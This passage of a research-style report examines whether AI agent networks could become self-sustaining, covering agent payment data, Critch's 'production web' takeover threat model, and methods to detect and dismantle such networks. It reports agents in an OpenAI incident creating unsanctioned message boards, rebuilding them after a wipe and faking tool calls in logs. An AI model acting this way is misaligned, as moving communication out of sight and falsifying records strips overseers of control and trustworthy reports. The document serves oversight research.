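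The records contain closed loops, but not ones in which agents sustain one another. In four clusters, someone funded a fleet of wallets, the fleet paid a central wallet, and all the money stayed in the cluster. A total of $779,489 passed through the four central wallets, but this was the same capital going round repeatedly. Services rank higher publicly when they complete more payments, and each payment cost the operators almost nothing because the go-between covered the fee. When the largest go-between began charging on 1 January 2026, the number of payments started its largest sustained fall, though some operators were winding down their fleets at about the same time.

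Outside these clusters, there is little sign of agents trading in circles. Pairs of wallets almost never paid each other in both directions, and almost no wallets belonged to a larger group in which payments could circulate. A fifth of all payments went to recipients that never paid anyone. The wallets that paid advertised services were much more active at some hours than at others, while the fictitious payers were active around the clock. Ling and colleagues interpret the uneven activity as a sign of human demand.

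a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an investor's account, gives an example of the usual arrangement. Sales teams have agents that pay automatically for information about potential customers. The payer is an agent, but the money and the need for the information come from people.

These records could miss a loop in which a seller spends its x402 income on computing by card or bank transfer, since neither would appear on the blockchain. But any such loop would have to be small, because agents seem to move little money. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, starts from $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. It then removes self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which leaves about half. Agents seem to account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that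 half, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months.

Hodge estimates that agents moved $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. That would cover 11 to 24 allowances the size of OpenLife's, which is $15 a day, or about $450 a month. The true amount may be higher, because Hodge's method tends to classify an agent as an ordinary script if it always pays the same price.

More recent figures also suggest that sellers earn little. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports $639,049 in payments to 84,314 sellers over 30 days, based on data collected on 3 August. That is an average of less than $8 per seller, and the total may include payments between linked wallets. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* puts the value of requests to 96,056 services at $74,931 for the 30 days to 2 December, an average of 78 cents per service. This total is the number of requests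 multiplied by the advertised price, so sellers could have received less.

Most agents don't use these systems. They work for a company or person who pays for their computing directly, so the figures provide a lot of evidence about the second degree of independence and almost none about the first.

### The production web

The third degree is still hypothetical. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, gives the best-known account of how a network might reach it. Critch imagines a "production web" of automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and other industries. The companies supply one another until they need nothing from outside the web. At first people benefit from cheap goods, but later they can't stop the companies, which eventually use up resources people need to live, such as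 farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells several versions of the story, which differ in whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first. They also differ in whether companies abandon human-run banks for digital currencies or the banks automate to keep up. They all end the same way, because the same competitive pressure rewards whoever takes the next step towards faster production.

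Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a simple example. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Someone is always leading the group, though the leader may change along the way.

Such a process can keep its roles filled without passing the succession test. A new agent may learn nothing from its predecessors and take up a role only because the situation rewards it. Similarly, OpenAI's agents started new message boards without having seen the first one.

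The argument has four premises:

1. Automated companies work and negotiate faster than others, so competition pushes every company to automate.
2. Automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they produce everything they need.
3. Owners and governments that slow the companies down lose ground to those that don't.
4. The companies' aims differ, at least slightly, from what people want.

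If all four premises hold, the network keeps running and growing even after it stops benefiting people, though nobody planned this. The first two premises are enough for a network of the third degree. The other two explain why people would lose control of it.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the second half of the argument. Christiano accepted that a company with well-aligned AI systems, which reliably did what its owners wanted, would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. But he argued that it would then use the proceeds for its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories. Christiano couldn't see at what point such a company would start to act against its owners, and suspected that the story relied on an unstated assumption that the AI systems were badly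 aligned.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. A board of directors might begin by meeting regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. When rivals pull ahead, the board tells the chief executive to act without the meetings, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they fail to agree, and the overall result is one no board wanted, even though each system followed its instructions.

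Christiano doubted that the careless companies would win. He argued that looking after people would take only a small fraction of a rich economy's resources, so a company that did so could still invest nearly as much as one that didn't. Critch answered that even small advantages add up over time, and that the parts of rival companies or countries devoted to production might cooperate better with one another than their owners do. Christiano replied that competition should work against this kind of cooperation, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them.

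This last point is the weakest part of Critch's case. Critch suggested that automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both would benefit, but that doesn't explain why they would put each other's interests ahead of their owners'. The reply about boards is stronger because it assumes only that people fail to cooperate, and doesn't require the companies' systems to work together.

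The disagreement matters more for the independence test than for the renewal test. If Christiano is right, a production web could supply all its own needs, but its owners could still end it by telling their companies to wind it down. If Critch is right, it could continue even if every owner preferred to stop.

Premise 1 is also open to doubt. One reader who recommends Critch's post still thinks Critch assumes too readily that companies adopt whatever is most efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist automation.

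As for premise 2, the agent-run businesses of 2026 still depend on people at nearly every step. Andon Market, for example, sells to human customers and employs human staff, and Andon Labs had to sign the lease.

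## How a self-sustaining agent network could be detected

An unintended network of AI agents would have no owner to announce it, and each company involved might see only its own agents doing ordinary work. Anyone looking for it would have to infer its existence from the traces its agents leave. The theory suggests five signs to look for.

| Sign | Data needed | Use on real agents so far |
|---|---|---|
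| The maxRAF algorithm finds a loop of steps that help one another | Each step's inputs, outputs and catalysts | None published |
| Agents mostly use one another's outputs, and little of their work reaches people | Who made and who used each artifact | Partial, on Moltbook |
| Roles and practices outlast all the early agents | Agents' identities and running times | Partial, on the OpenAI message board |
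| Activity continues in a copy of the system without its original task | A working copy of the system | None, apart from an accidental shutdown |
| Artifacts suddenly become much more repetitive | The content of the artifacts | Counts of duplicate messages |

### Running the algorithm on a log

The most direct method is to represent the agents' actions as a reaction network and run the maxRAF algorithm on it. This would require a log of what the agent needed at each step, what it made, and which tools, instructions and permissions helped. An analyst would also have to decide what counts as food, and should look for a RAF that is not a CAF, to rule out jobs whose materials and tools all come from outside.

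Ordinary logs show that an agent opened a file, but not whether the file helped. The closest thing to a suitable record comes from the OpenAI message board. Wijk and colleagues had a language model go through the agents' transcripts in sections and pick out, from each section, the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. Matching these lists showed which agents had used which messages. The model also scored how much each message an agent read changed what it did next, on a scale from 1 to 5.

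High scores could point to likely catalysts, but they are a model's estimates and don't come from comparing the same task with and without the message. The database also contained about 110,000 messages, far more than the board did, probably because it included many failed attempts to post. Wijk and colleagues used the database to sort messages by project and did not look for autocatalytic sets.

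If the log omits an input, the algorithm can report a RAF that doesn't exist. For example, if the log of the customer-support agents left out human approvals, the maxRAF would include the software release, and the agents would look more independent than they are.

The result can also depend on how the analyst sets up the network. Golnik and colleagues show that a list of reactions does not always determine the RAF. In one of their examples, the RAF depends on a modelling choice, although the reaction is stoichiometrically autocatalytic either way. It is therefore worth checking for both RAFs and stoichiometric autocatalysis.

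### Who makes the inputs and who uses the results

Members of an autocatalytic set supply much of what the other members need, so an analyst could track the share of agents' inputs that other agents made. Such a set can also persist without producing anything for outsiders, so the analyst could track the share of production chains whose final result no person uses.

Suppose eight agents at a software company each complete one step. The count excludes the paid language model access they all use.

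| Agent | Inputs from outside | Inputs from other agents | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web pages, ticket 1 | None | Index 1 |
| 2 | Ticket 2 | Index 1 | Script 1 |
| 3 | Ticket 3 | Script 1 | Answer to a customer |
| 4 | Web pages | Script 1 | Test suite 1 |
| 5 | None | Script 1, test suite 1 | Script 2 |
| 6 | Web pages | Script 2 | Index 2 |
| 7 | None | Index 2, test suite 1 | Status report |
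| 8 | None | Index 2, script 2 | Test suite 2 |

Other agents made 10 of the 16 inputs, or 63%. The share rose from 3 of 8 in the first four steps to 7 of 8 in the last four.

A chain ends at an output that no later step uses. This log has three such outputs: the answer, the status report and test suite 2. A customer read the answer, but no person used the other two outputs. Only the first three agents contributed to the answer.

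Suppose a manager read the status report on a screen that the log doesn't cover. Then only one of the three chains ends without human use, and seven of the eight agents contributed to something a person used. A single missing record can therefore change the result substantially. The log also misses anything that happens after it ends, and an agent could use test suite 2 the next day.

Neither share can establish that a loop exists. If ten agents work in a line, and each one after the first uses only the previous agent's output, other agents make 90% of the inputs, but nothing in the line renews anything else. Conversely, the members of a RAF may take all their inputs from outside and supply one another only with catalysts. The analyst should therefore separately count the tools and instructions that agents get from other agents.

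On Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, researchers have measured something similar by counting replies. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and the paper concludes that the social layer "largely fails to emerge". *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found that most comments in the first week never received a direct reply, and the replies that came usually arrived within seconds. Discussions on Reddit went much deeper and lasted much longer.

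These results are evidence against a self-sustaining organization on Moltbook, but not decisive evidence, because an agent can use a post without replying to it. A count of links would instead make the site look highly self-contained, because more than 80% of the web addresses that agents shared pointed to Moltbook's own infrastructure.

Detection also depends on how researchers define a link between agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) builds one network from which agents took part in the same discussions and another from who commented on whose posts. The first can link two agents even if neither read what the other wrote, so the comment network is closer to what the theory requires.

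### Roles after a complete change of agents

To apply the succession test, an analyst needs to know when each agent started and stopped, what it did, and what it had read before it took up a role.

The digital signatures on the OpenAI message board show why timing matters. The first agent published its key at 07:33 on 13 July, and 18 others followed within about two hours and twenty minutes. These agents were running at the same time, so this was imitation rather than succession. An analyst would need the agents' running times to judge whether the later group that adopted signatures was a case of succession, and no one has published them.

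Identifying the agents is difficult. Agents on the board chose their own names, and Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. They became more confident once they could trace messages to transcripts. In a random sample of 100 messages, their AI tools traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a probable source. Without such tracing, an agent that changes its name could look like two agents, and a successor that keeps its predecessor's name could go unnoticed.

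A person may also be acting through an agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish human-prompted agents from those acting on their own by measuring how regularly each agent posted. Moltbook agents typically wake on a schedule, at intervals of four hours or more, whereas people prompt them at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3.

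Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, which included an apparent religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. But posting rhythm is weak evidence about any single agent, because a person can schedule posts at regular times and an agent that decides each time whether to post will leave irregular gaps.

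Two other patterns can look like succession. First, a practice may come from the agents' instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in the checklist they ran. Second, new agents may keep choosing the same central member because it already has many connections. *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) reports an experiment in which four language models chose connections for newcomers to a simulated network. Over more than a million decisions, the models consistently favoured well-connected members. A hub can therefore form and persist even if no agent has a coordinating role to hand on.

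### Taking away the original task

In a removal test, researchers copy a system, remove something from the copy and see whether the agents' activity continues. Removing the artifact that started the network tests whether the agents have replaced it. Removing the original task tests whether the activity still depends on its original purpose.

The maxRAF algorithm can predict both results. In the customer-support example, once agents have written their own search scripts, deleting the script that started the loop should make little difference. But the agents need customer tickets to write new scripts. Without tickets, the algorithm removes the script-writing step and then the rest of the loop, so the loop should fail as its existing artifacts go out of date.

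The support loop would thus fail the second test even though it can sustain itself when it has its ordinary supplies, including tickets, so failure doesn't rule out a self-sustaining network. Continued activity without the task would be much stronger evidence, provided the test lasts long enough. A week would be too short for the three-artifact ring that halves every 31 days, because about 86% of its stock would remain. Small networks can also die out by chance, so researchers would need to test several copies and leave others unchanged for comparison.

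Najarro and colleagues propose experiments such as "ablation replays", which rerun a group's activity with some part missing. Agents' notes and memories suit this approach because researchers can read and edit them. But a safe copy of the network has to be cut off from real customers, websites and other companies' agents, any of which may keep the original going.

The closest thing to a removal test on real agents happened by accident, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular rhythms, well above the overall share. About three quarters of the agents that had looked autonomous never reappeared during the study. This suggests that the agents depended on people to restore their access. However, the 87.7% figure may be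 inflated, because the 44-hour gap makes a returning agent's posts look less regular unless the calculation excludes it.

### A sudden rise in repetition

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected the spread of self-replicators in their soup of random programs with a measure they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the bytes are when their order is ignored. K is the length of the shortest program that could produce the soup, and n is the number of bytes in the soup. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the team estimated K from the size of the soup after ordinary file compression.

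| Contents of the soup | H, in bits per byte | K/n, in bits per byte | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 8 | About 8 | About 0 |
| Only zeros | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Copies of one program made of 64 different bytes | 6 | About 0 | About 6 |

The measure therefore responds to copies of something varied, but not to noise or blank space.

The team also tagged every byte, and the tag moved with the byte whenever a program copied it. The soup began with about 8 million different tags. That number settled at about 3 million if there was no takeover, but dropped suddenly when a self-replicator spread. The team could use the tags to trace a takeover back to the program and the round in which it began.

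The test that Knierim and colleagues used to find self-replicators before they spread examines one program at a time:

1. Put the program in front of 64 random bytes and run the pair.
2. Move whatever is now in the second half to the front, add new random bytes and run the pair again. Continue until there have been five runs.
3. Repeat the whole process on separate tapes, and count how many of the program's 64 bytes appear in their original positions on at least three tapes.

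The test makes a similar count for the second halves and takes the lower number as the score. It classifies a program that scores at least 48 as a self-replicator, though any threshold above about 20 gives similar results. The test misses programs that copy themselves to the wrong position. It also gave a very high score to a program that shifted by two bytes in each run and would eventually have destroyed its own copying code.

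Researchers could test a suspicious note by showing it to new agents with unrelated tasks, passing what those agents write to another group, and checking how much of the note survives after five rounds. Agents often rephrase what they read, so the researchers would have to compare meaning as well as wording.

Both methods are better at finding copies than at finding sets whose members make one another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step description of self-replication leaves out multi-step autocatalysis. A large and varied autocatalytic set might never make the soup very repetitive.

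Repetition can also have ordinary causes, such as viral templates or a few very active accounts. Li cites an earlier analysis in which about a third of Moltbook messages were duplicates of viral templates. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, until the platform intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. A monitor could also miss real repetition if agents compress their files. Most of the files on the OpenAI message board were compressed archives, which look almost random until unpacked.

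### Measuring coordination

Researchers have also tried to measure directly whether agents act as a group. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ran 600 groups of ten agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the group succeeded if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. One of Riedl's tests calculates

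S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

where V is the group's error, X is one agent's guess, and I(a; b) is the amount of information that a gives about b. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added together.

To check that the scores didn't come from chance or from each agent's own habits, Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled data. The pooled results showed this kind of group effect under all three prompts. Groups settled into a stable pattern only when the prompt told agents to think about what the others might do.

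Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The test can reveal a tendency across hundreds of groups, but someone monitoring a single network would need a reliable result for that network. The study also used only one task.

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts together carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. The full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more parts, so researchers usually study pairs (4,950 in a network of 100 agents) or triples.

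Coordination and self-maintenance are different properties. Riedl's groups coordinated without renewing anything, but a network of identical agents might maintain itself and still score low, because identical parts give only redundant information. A high score is a reason to examine a group more closely, but it can't replace checking for the five signs.

### Healthy projects show the same signs

A successful software project would score high on most of these measures. Its contributors build on one another's code, its tools and tests help maintain each other, and newcomers take over from maintainers who leave. Many compilers, which turn source code into runnable software, are written in the language they compile. Each version can build the next, so the project would survive the removal of its first compiler.

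Supply chains also score high, because firms buy most of their inputs from other firms and many products, such as machine tools, never reach a consumer.

The signs indicate only that a network maintains itself. To judge whether it does harm, investigators would also have to find out what it produces, what resources it uses up, and whether its agents stop when people tell them to.

### What the logs leave out

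A real network could escape detection because agents use channels that nobody logs. The agents on the OpenAI message board also communicated through other parts of the same service and through outside websites, although OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the service. OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts it gave the investigators by searching for signs of the attack, and this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Agents can also falsify logs. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, apparently as small tests.

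The parts of a network may also belong to different owners. Suppose that in the support example, one company's agents build the index, a second company's write the search script, and a third company's write the tests. Each company sees its agents doing one job with help from an outside product. If it counts that product as food, it finds a trivial one-step RAF, and if it doesn't, it finds none. The companies can see the loop only if they combine their records.

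Finally, the log may omit a catalyst. If nobody records that the tests help agents write scripts, the algorithm deletes the script-writing step and then the rest of the loop. This error is more likely in larger loops. If a log captures each catalyst with 90% probability, and every step has only one, a three-step loop has a 73% chance of appearing complete, but a 20-step loop has only a 12% chance.

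Overlooking a single item is most likely to hide a self-sustaining set when that item helps with nearly everything, like the exceptional molecules in Kim and Sönmez's model. If an analyst missed a shared launcher program, for instance, the entire set could disappear from the results.

### The cost of one investigation

Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

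Even then, the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

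Examining 20,000 agents at $300 per transcript would cost about $6 million, not including experiments to measure how much each artifact helps. Recording inputs, outputs and tools as the agents work would probably be much cheaper. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct even the times of individual actions, because the transcripts they received gave only approximate start and end times.

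## Which interventions the theory suggests, and what they cost

An owner who finds an unwanted self-sustaining network has to decide what to take away from it. RAF theory suggests six levers, and it can also show which kinds of damage a network would repair by itself. The customer-support loop is small enough to try them all by hand:

r1: M + W → D (catalyst S); r2: M + D + T → S (catalyst Q); r3: M + S + W → Q (catalyst D).
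M is paid model access, W web pages, T customer tickets, D the document index, S the search script and Q the test suite.

| Lever | Example | Effect on the loop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a food input | Stop supplying web pages | r1 and r3 become impossible | All other work with web pages stops |
| Remove a transformation | Forbid agents to write search scripts | r2 never happens | Nobody gets new scripts |
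| Remove a catalyst | Stop agents from using scripts to build indexes | r1 becomes slow | Indexing takes longer |
| Add an inhibitor | Install a check that rejects agents' changes to scripts | r2 fails | The check also rejects useful repairs |
| Speed up decay | Give shared files and permissions an expiry date | The loop must produce faster to survive | Agents redo useful work |
| Divide the ecosystem | Keep index builders and script writers on separate systems | r1 can't get S, and r2 can't get D | Useful sharing stops too |

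Cutting off an input is a stronger intervention than removing a catalyst. If agents can't use scripts for indexing, they can still build indexes slowly, and r2 and r3 can use those indexes as before. The algorithm would no longer find a RAF, but the work would continue if agents built indexes faster than they lost them.

A cut to an input also has to last, because the files remain and the loop can resume as soon as the input returns. In the three-artifact ring, where each artifact lasts 2.5 days on average, a stock of 100 copies would take about 12 days to fall to one after production stopped, so a weekend without computing time would do little to stop the loop.

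### Deleting artifacts

Deleting files is the most obvious response, but it often fails because the rest of the loop can remake them.

| Deleted | What remains | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of D, S and Q | The other two | Agents remake it with the usual help |
| D and Q | S | Agents remake both with the usual help |
| D and S | Q | Agents must build one index without a script |
| S and Q | D | Agents must write one script without tests |
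| D, S and Q | Nothing | Agents must do both of those slow jobs, or someone must supply a script |

If the owner deletes only the index, agents use the script to rebuild it from web pages. Assuming that agents rarely manage the slow jobs, deleting all three artifacts stops the loop until someone restarts it. A forgotten backup of the script would be enough to restart it.

Removing a step has a more lasting effect. The loop is irreducible, so removing any one of its three steps ends it permanently, as long as the step stays forbidden and agents have no other way to do what it did.

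### A second route to the same product

Suppose agents can also write the test suite directly from customer tickets:

r6: M + T → Q (catalyst S).

The network now contains two irreducible RAFs, {r1, r2, r3} and {r1, r2, r6}. Removing only r3 or only r6 fails, because the other still makes the tests. Removing either r1 or r2 still works, since both sets need them. An owner who had studied the network before r6 existed might have chosen to remove r3 and concluded that this was enough.

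The best place to intervene is therefore a step with no substitute, which may not be the busiest step or the one that makes the most valuable product.

The number of irreducible RAFs in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to stop. Hordijk and colleagues describe a network built from N pairs of alternative steps, in which every irreducible RAF uses one step from each pair. With 20 pairs, the network has more than a million irreducible RAFs. No single removal stops them all, but removing both steps of any one pair does.

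### Finding the smallest sufficient removal

Checking a proposed removal takes one run of the maxRAF algorithm on the list with those steps deleted. Repeating this for each step individually finds every step whose removal alone leaves no RAF. In the network with r6, this takes four runs and finds r1 and r2. Steel and colleagues point out that every RAF in a network must contain all such steps, because a RAF that lacked one would survive that step's removal.

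If no single step is sufficient, the owner can test pairs, but the number of runs grows quickly with the size of the group. A network of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs. At 30 milliseconds per run, roughly what the algorithm needed for *E. coli*, testing every pair would take about four hours. Testing every group of three would take 58 days, and every group of four about 39 years.

No method is likely to avoid this growth in every case. Steel and Hordijk proved that in networks where every step uses only food as inputs, a RAF exists exactly when the catalysis links contain a loop, counting a step with a food catalyst as a loop by itself. Stopping every RAF in these networks therefore means removing enough steps to break every loop. Finding the fewest such steps is the feedback vertex set problem, which is NP-hard. Since these networks are a special case, finding the smallest sufficient removal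 is also NP-hard for networks in general.

An owner with a complete list of the irreducible RAFs can eliminate every RAF by removing one step from each, according to a theorem by Steel and colleagues. It is usually best to choose steps that appear in many of them. If removing one step from each ever leaves a RAF, the list was incomplete. Testing every possible choice takes nine runs for two irreducible RAFs with three steps each, but up to ten billion for ten RAFs with ten steps each.

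When there are too many irreducible RAFs to list, an owner can still map the effects of removing single steps. Hordijk and colleagues proved that a RAF has at most as many maximal proper subRAFs as it has steps. These are the smaller RAFs inside it that are not contained in any other smaller RAF inside it. The owner can find them by removing each step in turn and recording what survives.

Targeting autocatalytic cores, the smallest networks that can amplify themselves, is also difficult. Bendeks and Kuperberg (2026) proved in *Detecting autocatalytic cores* that even deciding whether a reaction network contains a core is NP-complete, including when every reaction is reversible.

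### Removals in a real network

*Autocatalytic sets in E. coli metabolism* reports how removing reactions affects a naturally occurring network. The study removed reactions one after another in random order, and did this ten times. Most removals barely changed the size of the maxRAF, but a few shrank it by hundreds of reactions or more.

The number of reactions a molecule catalyses was a poor guide to its importance. PRPP catalyses only one reaction, yet removing it eliminated 1,377 of the maxRAF's 1,787 reactions, because PRPP is also a required input for making NADH, another essential molecule. Quinones catalyse 60 reactions, but removing them eliminated only 98.

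The steps that bring in outside material mattered even more. In 63 of the reactions, less than 4% of the maxRAF, food supplied all the inputs and a catalyst. Removing them left only 17 reactions. An owner of agents might likewise get the largest effect by removing the few steps that turn web pages, tickets or other outside material into something the rest of the network can use.

These 63 reactions also show why "leave no RAF" can be the wrong aim. Each reaction is a RAF by itself, as an agent doing a paid job with bought tools would be, so eliminating every RAF would mean stopping all such jobs. A more sensible aim is to leave no RAF that depends on an uncatalysed first step, since these are the ones that contain a loop able to amplify itself.

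Cutting food inputs was less predictable. The original food set had 438 items, and removing any one of 321 of them made no difference to the maxRAF. Removing all 321 shrank it, because the network needed about six of them but could use different combinations. For example, ATP, ADP and GTP could replace one another. Finding the smallest food set that supports a given RAF is another NP-complete problem.

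### Expiry dates

Setting an expiry date on shared files requires less knowledge of the network than targeted removal. In *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network*, a RAF is viable only if the net production of every non-food item is at least δ, the rate at which items drift away. At fixed production rates, raising δ can make a viable RAF fail but can never make a failing one viable. An owner can therefore shorten the life of all shared files without knowing which ones support a loop.

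The three-artifact ring shows how short the life must be. In its growing version, each artifact leads to half a successor a day, so the ring stops growing if the average life falls from 2.5 days to two. If the owner deletes every artifact that reaches age A, the average life becomes

(1 − e^(−0.4A)) / 0.4 days,

which equals two when A is about four. So an expiry date of less than four days on all three kinds of artifact would make the ring shrink. If only one kind expires, the limit has to be about 1.8 days.

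Expiry dates on files work only if the agents can't extend them. They also remove useful files along with harmful ones, and a four-day limit would be unworkable for a project that needs its records for years.

### Inhibitors

An inhibitor can be efficient because it blocks a step however many catalysts the step has. If the owner doesn't know the network, Kauffman and Steel suggest spreading inhibition evenly, which leaves the fewest uninhibited RAFs on average for a given average amount of inhibition. A set of 20 items and 20 steps has a 67% chance of escaping inhibition if each item has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking each step, but a 98% chance if one item in 1,000 blocks everything and the rest block nothing. An owner who knows the network can do better by aiming a single inhibitor at r1 or r2.

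Mossel and Steel proved that deciding whether a RAF exists is NP-complete once items can block reactions, so inhibitors can make the result hard to check. Hordijk and colleagues note an exception when the inhibitor is part of the food set. No uninhibited RAF can then include the blocked step, so one can delete that step and run the usual algorithm. A check that the owner supplies and agents can't alter is therefore better than scattered rules that agents' own work may switch on or off.

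Inhibition also creates a risk for the other interventions. If one group of agents keeps breaking a second group's tests by reformatting a shared file, stopping the first group could allow the second to form a self-sustaining loop. Without inhibition this can't happen, because any RAF that remains after a removal already existed before it.

### Dividing the ecosystem

In the network with r6, any barrier that keeps the products of r1 and r2 apart stops both loops. A barrier around r3 alone has no lasting effect, because r6 replaces r3.

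*Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* describes simulations of larger networks with two families of molecules that could catalyse each other's reactions but not combine. The researchers generated 500 networks at each catalysis level and compared several patterns of catalysis. Half the networks contained a RAF at a level of about 1.25 when molecules catalysed reactions only within their own family, and at about 1.3 with catalysis between families. Dividing the molecules into families made RAFs slightly more likely because each family provided a separate chance for one to form, although the RAFs were mostly smaller.

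That comparison kept the average level of catalysis the same. A real barrier would usually lower it, because agents would lose access to the tools on the other side. If half of all help crosses the boundary, a barrier reduces a starting level of 2 to 1, where RAFs are very unlikely in this model. The same barrier reduces a starting level of 4 to 2, where nearly every network has an RAF, so the owner probably ends up with two self-sustaining networks instead of one.

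A barrier may also limit a network's spread without preventing it from forming, as limits on copying did for self-replicators in experiments by Knierim and colleagues. Limiting the spread may be enough for an owner.

### What happened to OpenAI's board

Two events in July 2026 accidentally tested these interventions. After OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board, other agents started new ones within about two days. When many agents' runs later ended at once, activity on the main board fell sharply.

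Both events fit the view that deleting artifacts is less effective than removing the inputs and conditions that produce them. After the wipe, OpenAI still supplied computing time, difficult tasks and a service that agents could write to. But one case can't establish the general claim. The new boards arose in a different test, and training may have carried the idea over from the first. And the later fall in activity is unsurprising, because agents that aren't running can't post. The agents that remained kept using the board.

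A better test would use several copies of the same agent population. Researchers could delete the messages in some copies, reduce the computing budget in others, remove the impossible tasks from a third group and leave the rest unchanged. Removing the impossible tasks might interfere least with useful work, since most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no model had solved.

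### Useful networks, many suppliers and agents that respond

Any intervention that stops a harmful loop would also stop a useful one with the same structure. In the support example, the company's software releases need the test suite as an input and the index as a catalyst. If the owner forbids r1, the releases stop too. Cutting off customer tickets would also end the loop, but the company ran the agents to answer those tickets. Because healthy projects show the same signs as unwanted networks, an owner should have evidence of harm before intervening, and should start with an intervention that is easy to reverse.

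The owner may also not control the essential input. If five companies each sell model access, all five have to refuse in order to cut it off. If each has an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 59%. Models that anyone can download are even harder to withdraw, because no supplier can recall the copies. An owner in this position might do better to look for a step that only one company's agents can perform.

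The most serious objection is that the theory works from a fixed list of steps. Unlike a molecule that has lost its catalyst, an agent that still has a task to finish may look for another way to do it. In the example, agents that could no longer carry out r3 might think of r6 themselves, and the original analysis would no longer be correct. People can also restore a service they rely on without knowing what else it supports. So the owner needs to update the list and rerun the algorithm after each intervention.

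Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI case, made a similar point about security in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because more capable agents with the same motives will look for new gaps. If Cotra is right, changing what agents are trying to do would be a more durable fix than closing gaps one by one.

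Because agents can respond to instructions, owners may also be able to stop one by telling it to, which chemists can't do with molecules. Developers can also change how a model behaves in every run at once, which amounts to removing a transformation everywhere. Most agent products depend on a few families of models, so such a change could affect a network that spans many companies. It would also affect all the useful work done with those models, and it relies on training that doesn't always have the intended effect.

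### Proposals for governing agent ecosystems

People have proposed rules for agent ecosystems mainly to prevent fraud, accidents and misuse, but the rules would also act on self-sustaining networks.

Spending limits reduce one food input, money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a person sign a mandate that restricts what an agent may buy, for example by price and time. The time restriction also speeds up decay, because the permission runs out. But a limit on each agent doesn't set a limit for the whole network, so a thousand agents that may each spend $15 a day can together spend $15,000 a day.

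Identifying agents is not an intervention by itself, but it can show who is able to intervene. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers that could link an agent to the person or company responsible for it. It also proposes separate channels for agents' traffic, which would make it easier to divide an ecosystem, and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions. A rollback works like deleting artifacts, so a loop may rebuild whatever a single rollback removes.

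Liability acts through the people who supply the inputs. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the law governing human agents and their employers, and treats liability as one of the principles that should guide governance. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to cut a budget or forbid a risky step. The incentive is weaker if three companies each run one step of a loop, because each step may be harmless on its own and each company may be unaware of the whole loop.

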